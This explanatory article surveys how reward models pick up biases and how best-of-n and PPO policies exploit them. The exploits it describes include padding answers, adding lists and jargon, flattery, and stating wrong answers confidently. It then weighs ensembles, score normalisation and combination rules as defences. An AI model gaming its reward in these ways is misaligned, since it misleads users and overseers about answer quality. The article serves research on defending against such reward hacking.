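# Ensembles, weight merging and disentangled training as defences against reward-model bias

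## How reward models acquire biases and how optimisation exploits them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would like the answer. Developers of large language models rely on these scores because human judges cannot rate every answer generated during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses: developers filter fine-tuning data with the scores, train a language model to raise them, or draw several answers and keep the one that scores highest. The language model that they train, or whose answers they select, is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

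A reward model learns from a limited set of judgements, and some of its mistakes are systematic. Many reward models overrate answers that are long, full of lists, confident in tone or flattering to the user. These properties are called spurious features because they raise the score but do not by themselves make the answer better. A bias of this kind might lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy by a few points. It does more damage in a reward model, because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers the reward model overrates.

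### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two answers, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from paid annotators, votes on a website or, increasingly, another language model. The labels are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. To build the reward model, engineers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a reward head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal features into a score.

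The standard training rule comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward model's score. The loss on the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss.

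Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the observed label is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other answer, that probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability of the observed label, so the gradient is almost three times as large when the model ranks the pair wrongly (0.73) as when it ranks it correctly (0.27).

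Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1 and the loss at 0.31. The same holds for any constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt, so the data can never determine it. This is harmless with a single reward model, since optimisation only needs to compare answers to the same prompt, but it matters when several models' scores are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that a median or minimum across models is meaningless if each model has a different constant. They therefore add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

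A preference label records which answer won, but not why. If chosen answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, a reward model can lower its loss by learning to favour accuracy, length or a mixture of the two.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of answers that reach the user. Researchers measure this shift with the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and original probabilities, taken over answers from the new distribution.

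For best-of-n the divergence has a short formula. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given one. A single random draw has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which works out to

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 draws this comes to 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and with 1,000 draws to 5.9. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely answers, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For long free-text answers, which almost never repeat, the bound is close to the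 true value.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where the penalty weight λ sets the price of moving away from the starting point. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective in small, capped steps, each of which makes answers likelier if they scored better than a second network had predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each answer's score with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.

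The ideal solution of the penalised objective multiplies the initial probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ). Small scoring errors matter because this factor is exponential. If λ is 0.2 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers will be about 150 times too high.

### Overoptimisation

As optimisation proceeds, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality at some point stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. Early work on language models reported it only in passing, because tracing the whole curve with human judges would have required an enormous number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores stood in for true preference.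 The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted two simple forms:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

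The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the loss that overtakes it. For best-of-n, the peak lies at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it correctly predicted results at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the decline. The KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold score and divergence. In their setting it worked like early stopping, though they warned that this result might depend on their hyperparameters.

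They also calculated the real gain if the proxy's errors were pure noise. If the proxy's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then the real gain is the apparent gain times Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Since it did fall, the proxies' errors must have been something other than independent noise, or the noise must not have been normally distributed.

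Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind is an expensive way to postpone the peak, because the benefit grows slowly with data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a law, which they then fitted to the results, in which the achievable gain grows as the square root of either log M or the KL budget, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. In their model, ten times as much data raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted far worse.

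### From a slight preference to a strong reward

Gold-model experiments show that proxy reward models fail, but not which flaws the policy exploits. The best-studied flaw is length bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced it from the data to the trained policy on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT (general questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated labels).

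| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

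In the WebGPT column, the data favour longer answers the least, yet the reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. A network that could only use which of two answers was longer would minimise the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer one log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. The imbalance in the labels is therefore far too small to account for a correlation of 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs the gap stayed near zero, and the model had learned almost nothing from them. The pairs with large gaps were mostly ones where the longer answer was preferred, and when the model ranked a pair wrongly by a large margin, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length is easier to detect than quality, so a minority of easy pairs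 shapes the score. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often removed the correlation between length and score, but left accuracy at 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing.

Optimisation then strengthens this tendency. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bins and compared scores within each bin before and after PPO. On WebGPT, scores within bins barely improved, and the policy gained mainly by writing longer answers. Scores within bins improved more on Stack, partly because its answers were already near the length limit. Tripling the KL penalty held WebGPT answers to 120 tokens and reduced the overall gain, but length still accounted for about 85% of it. PPO with a reward based only on length beat the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against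 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. A simulated judge made those comparisons and may itself favour long answers, so the similar win rates also cast doubt on this measure of success.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same drift on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, where PPO lengthened one policy's answers by about a third. They also trained a summarisation policy with and without a KL penalty. Without it, summaries grew to more than four times the length and lost 58 to 42 when GPT-4 judged them. A penalty can therefore limit the harm in a task where brevity is part of quality, even if the reward model's error remains.

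Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounder, which is difficult to correct for cleanly because it is entangled with the things people care about. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness and no method should remove it, although the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. Research reviewed in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) traces reliance on spurious features to two properties of the data: the labels' average bias towards the feature and the feature's correlation with real quality. Balancing the labels corrects the average bias but can leave the correlation in place.

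The pattern extends beyond length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 answer pairs from a popular training set. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on that set scored the list version higher in 89.5% of test pairs that differed mainly in formatting. People also liked the lists in those test pairs, so comparing the two figures overstates the models' error. Jargon is a clearer case. Annotators had chosen the jargon-laden answer only 54.4% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on most of the jargon test pairs. Across all five features studied, the average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

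### The problem in current reward models

Newer reward models are trained on better data but are still biased, though the biases have changed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. An older model still rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it was hedged.

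*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes editing the reward head as a remedy, also introduces a broader test called RewardHackBench. The test has 1,203 pairs of answers and covers 13 kinds of attack. Each pair has a good answer and a "hacked" one with a single deliberate flaw. For the legal and compliance questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model wrote the flawed versions, and law students reviewed the pairs. The hacked answers in this part are on average only 1% longer than the good ones, so a bias towards length cannot explain the results.

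Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the held-out pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. But five of the eight fell below 50% on at least one attack. One 3-billion-parameter model picked the good answer only 21.4% of the time when the attack removed proper caveats from professional advice. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, which was lower than the average for a 3-billion-parameter model.

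Even these figures come from an audit distribution, a fixed set of prompts and answers written in advance. During optimisation, the policy generates its own answers, which form the policy-induced distribution and drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. A good benchmark result therefore does not show that the reward model scores those answers accurately.

### Individual and shared errors

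Two copies of a reward model trained on the same pairs will disagree about some answers if their reward heads start from different random values and they see the data in a different order. Some errors are individual, where one copy gives a bad answer a high score by accident of its training run and a second copy will probably not repeat it. Copies can also share an error that comes from the data. If longer or more flattering answers tend to win in the training pairs, every copy can learn to favour length or flattery.

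Eisenstein and colleagues give examples of an individual error and a shared one from reward models trained on the same dialogue data. One model gave a high score to an off-topic reply, which the other models in the ensemble could outweigh. But all the models gave high scores to a wordy reply that failed to address the request, and a vote could not have exposed this mistake because they agreed. Whether an ensemble can remove an error therefore depends much more on whether its other members make the same error than on the error's size.

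An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, which reduces errors specific to one model but leaves shared errors largely intact. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one network. Errors specific to single training runs tend to cancel, and scoring takes no more compute than with one model. Disentangled training targets shared errors by training a separate component, often a second reward head, to capture a bias such as length, then leaving that component out of the final score.

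## Scoring with several reward models at once

In best-of-n or reinforcement learning, an ensemble replaces a single reward model's score with the combined score of its k members. The technique predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips. They fitted several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also asked people to compare the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, though in some tasks this made the agent worse.

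Coste and colleagues later ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation in language models. Their results depend on how the ensemble members differ and how their scores are combined.

### Training the members

Ensemble members can correct one another's errors only if they differ. Coste and colleagues trained all members from the same pretrained language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same settings. They varied only the random seed, which determined the reward head's initial values and the order of the pairs. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they did not resample the data, because reward models trained on less data performed worse.

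The members of a fine-tune ensemble start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues also built pretrain ensembles, whose members start from models pretrained with different seeds. These members are more diverse, but they take far more compute because each needs its own pretraining run.

Validation loss is a poor predictor of which reward model will resist overoptimisation, so training several copies and keeping the one with the lowest loss, though simpler than using an ensemble, is not a reliable safeguard. When Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n against each of their five ensemble members separately, the member with the highest validation loss did not suffer overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did.

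### Putting the scores on a common scale

Each ensemble member can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its Bradley–Terry loss. These constants don't affect the ranking of answers by average score, because they shift every answer's average by the same amount, but they can change the ranking by minimum score, because they affect which member's score is lowest.

Suppose three reward models score two answers. Answer A receives 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9, and answer B receives 4.5, 1.0 and 0.8. If answers are ranked by their lowest score, A wins by 1.8 to 0.8. Subtracting 4 from both of the first model's scores changes neither its 2.5-point preference for B nor its loss on the pair. But the lowest scores are now −2.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins. Both come from the first model, so the other two no longer influence the result. The median can fail in a similar way if a different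 constant is added to each model's scores. When the constants are far enough apart, the median is always the score from the model with the middle constant.

The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training loss prevents this. It is the extra term on the right:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

They set η to 0.01. For a pair with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, the extra term is 0.01 × (1.5 + 0.5)² = 0.04. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the first term unchanged but raise the extra term to about 408. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 keep the gap at 1 and bring the extra term to zero. The extra term therefore pushes all members trained on the same pairs to place zero midway between the two answers' scores. Pairs of excellent answers and pairs of poor ones both end up centred on zero, which does no harm as long as optimisation compares answers to the same prompt.

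TRL, a widely used open-source training library, offers this term as an option, according to Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*. The recommended weight is again 0.01, but the option is off by default. A developer who trains several reward models with the default settings and takes the minimum score may therefore run into the problem in the example above.

Developers can also remove the constants after training. In best-of-n, all candidates answer the same prompt, so subtracting each model's average over the candidates removes its constant exactly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a related correction to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The logarithm of how much more likely training has made an answer serves as an implicit reward.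 The method trains several such policies, centres each one's implicit reward for each prompt using answers held out from that policy's training, and then takes the minimum.

Members can also differ in how widely their scores spread, and a model with a wide spread carries more weight in an average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, rescale each member's scores by subtracting a fixed offset and dividing by a fixed scale, both set using data kept separate from training, search and final evaluation. They warn that this global correction does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. A member might score answers to coding questions a point too high and poems a point too low. If the data contain equal numbers of both, its overall average is correct, but every score is still off by a point.

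### Combining the scores

With the scores r₁ to rₖ on a common scale, the main rules are:

mean: R = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

minimum, or worst-case optimisation: R = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

variance penalty, or uncertainty-weighted optimisation: R = mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)²

median: R = the middle value of r₁, …, rₖ

Here λ is the weight on the penalty for disagreement among the members. It is separate from the weight on the KL penalty, for which the previous section used the same letter. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a suitable λ for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores.

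The table applies the rules to answers A and B and to a third answer, C, with λ set to 0.5. Suppose that A is good and that B and C are bad.

| Answer | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| B (bad, one model overrates it) | 4.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| C (bad, all models overrate it) | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 3.0 |

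Between A and B, the mean picks B because its one score of 4.5 outweighs its two low ones. The other rules pick A. The variance penalty puts A ahead for any λ above 0.07, so λ does not need fine tuning here. When C is added, every rule picks C.

Cautious rules can undervalue a good answer when one member scores it too low. Suppose a very good answer scores 3.5, 3.4 and 0.9 because the third model underrates it. The minimum is 0.9 and the variance-penalised score is 1.88, so both rules rank it below A. The median is 3.4, unaffected by the low score just as it was by the high one for B. The minimum also acts like a penalty on disagreement, though its formula makes this less obvious. With five members whose errors follow the same normal distribution, it is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

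Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (the abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback), derived the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain and the members' scores as samples from its distribution. An imagined adversary can shift that distribution towards low rewards, but pays a price of β for each unit of KL divergence from the original. The score that results from the adversary's best move is

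R = −β log( (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β) )

When β is very large, the adversary has little effect and R is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, R approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, R equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

The full formula and the variance penalty give answer B different scores because its reward-model scores are far from normally distributed. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a β of 1, for which the full formula gives B a score of 1.29. The variance penalty gives 0.66, which is lower than the score from any of the three models. Most of B's variance comes from one very high score, and the penalty counts deviations above the mean as much as those below it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the distribution's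 shape beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting β equal to the weight on the KL penalty, so that developers would no longer have to choose λ. But Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main PPO runs, which would make λ 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL weight need not be equal. Their formula shows how the rules are related, but developers still have to find λ by experiment.

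### How far correlated errors limit an ensemble

Every rule fails on answer C because its scores agree as closely as A's do. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores cannot reveal such an error without outside information or further assumptions. Three scores near 3 are equally consistent with an answer worth 3 that all the models judge correctly and an answer worth 0 that they all overrate by 3 points.

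Errors that are only partly shared also weaken an ensemble. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the mean has variance

σ² · (1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k)

Averaging five independent members leaves a fifth of the variance of a single member. If the members have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, 60% remains, about as much as with 1.7 independent members, and adding more members cannot reduce it below 50%.

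Afrin and Shihab connect this variance to best-of-n. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the winning answer is at most √(2v log n) plus a constant for the prompt, where v is the variance of the combined error and n is the number of answers drawn. Let σ be the standard deviation of one model's error. For 12,500 draws, the largest number that Coste and colleagues tried, the square-root term is 4.3σ with one model, 1.9σ with five independent models, and 3.4σ with five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Partial correlation removes much of the protection, even before any error is common to all members.

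### Coste and colleagues' experiment

Coste and colleagues used open models to repeat the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the Pythia family. The proxy reward models, also built from Pythia models, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for simulating human feedback.

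The researchers first fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then wrote two answers to each instruction and the gold model scored both, which produced labels for 46,000 prompts. The researchers also made a second version of the dataset in which they flipped 25% of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained five reward models for each ensemble, and individual models reached 60 to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs. For best-of-n they drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many answers to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 hours on A100 processors. PPO ran for 3,000 steps.

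In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the single-model average with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with 25% of labels wrong. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance led to no overoptimisation up to the largest n. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation with noisy labels, as the example of answer B suggests it would. With clean labels, even single models produced little visible overoptimisation, so ensembles had less to prevent.

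A percentage gain in gold score is hard to interpret because it depends on how badly the single models did. The researchers also counted how often the ensemble's answer had a higher gold score than a single model's answer to the same prompt. The table gives these win rates as percentages for reward models trained with 25% label noise.

| Method and reward model size | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
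|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 44 million | 60.2 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion (6,000 steps) | 56.2 | 62.9 | 63.1 |

In the setting with the 75% gain, the ensembles won on about 58% of prompts. Mainly avoiding a minority of very bad answers would explain such a large average gain with a modest win rate, if that is what the ensembles did. The mean did almost as well there as the two cautious rules, although only the mean overoptimised. The choice of rule mattered more in PPO, where the mean trailed by roughly 7 to 8 points with the smallest and the largest reward models. The PPO figures are less precise, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across the five single models used for comparison.

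Overoptimisation was also harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. The mean required a larger KL weight than the minimum or the variance penalty, and with noisy labels it did best at 0.1.

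During PPO with noisy labels, the variance among the five members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The growth under the mean suggests that the policy was finding answers that some members overrated and others did not. The smaller increase under the penalty is weaker evidence of better judgement, since the penalty rewards low variance directly, but the better gold scores do show that avoiding disagreement helped.

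The results held under most changes to the setup. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models, more data or noise raised to 35%. In PPO runs extended to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level.

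In a few sample answers, the ensembles curbed repetition but did not make the facts reliable. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right airport, then repeated several times that it was "a major hub". The policies trained with the cautious rules wrote more varied answers, but one placed the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of downtown. These are single examples, but small reward models are unlikely to encode such distances, and combining their scores does not supply the missing information.

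### What the experiment leaves out

The same gold reward model supplied the labels and measured success. If it overrates long answers, longer answers count as an improvement, and proxies that learn this preference are not counted as wrong. The deliberately wrong labels add noise but do not imitate annotators who consistently favour length or flattery. The experiment therefore tests ensembles mainly against errors from noisy labels and limited reward models. It provides much less evidence about biases that all members learn from human judgements.

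The ensemble members also had little opportunity to differ, because they shared a pretrained base, a dataset and every setting except the seed. It is encouraging that they helped anyway, but the experiments don't show how much more a diverse ensemble would achieve. Coste and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and with larger language models. They also kept the reward models fixed throughout PPO, whereas some developers retrain them on fresh human labels as the policy changes. They leave open whether ensembles would bring similar gains with retraining.

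For the main PPO comparison, the researchers gave each method the KL weight that led to the best final gold score, and they chose λ for its performance too. Developers could not make these choices this way, because gold scores exist only in simulations. This objection is limited because the two cautious rules matched or beat the average single model at every KL weight tested, and λ had little effect over a wide range.

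Eisenstein and colleagues raise a different concern about the PPO curves, which trace gold score and divergence over one training run. A policy partway through training may not have the highest reward attainable at its current divergence, so the curve can understate what optimisation would achieve there. They instead trained a separate policy for each KL weight, roughly to convergence. Using human preference labels, they found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and that the mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules.

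Scoring with five full reward models also takes five times the memory and computation of scoring with one, for every answer the policy generates. Researchers have therefore looked for less demanding variants that share most of their parameters.

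## Errors that every model in an ensemble shares

An ensemble is worth the extra computation only if its members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned all their members from one pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found signs that such members are too alike. They trained ensembles on people's comparisons of summaries, giving each member its own randomly initialised reward head and a random half of the data. Training on the pairs of summaries that members disagreed about most worked no better than training on pairs chosen at random. It should have worked better if members disagreed most where they were most likely to be wrong.

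Gleave and Irving then built a test using labels generated by a reward model trained on all the human data, so they knew the correct probability of each label. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the correlation was weak because the members shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several language models instead.

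### Pretrain and fine-tune ensembles compared

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that suggestion. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of web text each model saw. The researchers then fine-tuned every model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Five reward models that share a pretraining seed make a fine-tune ensemble, and five with different pretraining seeds make a pretrain ensemble.

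All three tasks used data labelled by people. The policy had to summarise Reddit posts, continue conversations as a helpful assistant, or summarise news articles without contradicting them. For the news task, the reward models learned from pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other.

The 25 reward models for a given task and size had similar accuracy on held-out data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used the models to select answers. When choosing between two summaries of a post, two of these summary models agreed 78% of the time if they had different pretraining seeds and 86% if they had the same seed. With 64 summaries to choose from, agreement fell to 26% and 43%, respectively.

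The scores also show how much error can go undetected when models share a pretraining seed. When a model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score was 2.21 points higher than for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries only 1.96 points above random ones, and models with different seeds only 1.68 points above. Comparing with different-seed models therefore showed that 0.53 points of the apparent gain were peculiar to the selecting model or its pretraining. Comparing with same-seed models revealed less than half of that, and less than a third at the two smaller sizes. The remaining 1.68 points may include errors common to all 25 models, which no comparison among them can detect.

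Pretrain ensembles also chose better answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected answer above one from the unoptimised policy. The ensembles ranked answers by mean score, choosing from 64 per prompt for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
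| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

With the largest models, the fine-tune ensemble beat a single model by 2 points on summaries, and the pretrain ensemble beat it by nearly 5. But on summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter reward model did as well as a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, which have more parameters in total. On dialogue, the ensemble did slightly better.

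The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation for the 3-billion-parameter reward models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The advantage of pretrain ensembles over fine-tune ensembles was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

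Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and overoptimisation became obvious. The next table shows the average score that the larger T5 model gave to dialogue policies trained against the smallest reward models. The ensembles again used the mean of their members' scores.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
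|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty, the choice of ensemble hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the fine-tune ensemble. The pretrain ensemble lets the policy move further before quality falls, but its score also drops at the weakest penalty. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the score never falls under a pretrain ensemble. However, win rates judged by PaLM 2 decline as policies move away from their starting point, so an evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward models can miss overoptimisation.

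### Habits that survived the ensemble

On the news task, ensembles helped little, whether or not their members shared a pretraining seed. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models favoured the same easy strategy of writing very little. A short summary with no numbers makes few claims that could contradict the article, but it is also less useful.

To look for other strategies of this kind, they compared policies trained against a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models with policies trained against its individual members. They found five habits that the ensemble did not prevent:

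- In dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for chosen and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although the summaries people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected.
- The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post also doubled. People had shown only a slight preference for copying.
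- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also lost many of their numbers.

These statistics do not measure quality directly, and a longer summary can be better, but the policies went far beyond anything in the preference data. Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble developed the same habits. With three of the five members, about 50% of the policy's outputs were lists, and the same was true with the full ensemble, so an error can evidently dominate an average without being equally strong in every member.

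The list habit is the hardest to explain, because people chose lists no more often than they rejected them. It may have come from pretraining, or from some other feature of good answers that tends to accompany lists. Balancing the labels for list formatting would not have removed it, since they were already balanced.

Penalising disagreement between the reward models would not necessarily have helped. Disagreement is a reasonable guide to uncertainty near the boundary between chosen and rejected answers, but it is often too low for answers unlike the training data. Suppose five reward models have each learned to reward length, by 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points per extra word. Ten extra words add 0.2 points to the mean score, which a real difference in quality can easily outweigh. A hundred extra words add 2 points, but the standard deviation across the models is only 0.14, so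 subtracting it would barely reduce the reward for padding. With a variance penalty of weight 0.5, the combined score would keep rising until the answer was 10,000 words longer.

### Why Coste and colleagues found less overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues had found that cautious ensembles, with a small KL penalty, stopped overoptimisation. Different labels probably explain much of the contrast. Their simulated labels contained random mistakes but no consistent bias that counted as an error, whereas models trained on human labels can all learn the same bias towards length or copying.

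Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for failures in more ways, using a second evaluator from outside the training data and inspecting the answers. The two experiments differ in tasks, model families and training length, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the results are compatible with each other if ensembles reduce the errors of individual models but not the errors those models share.

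### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

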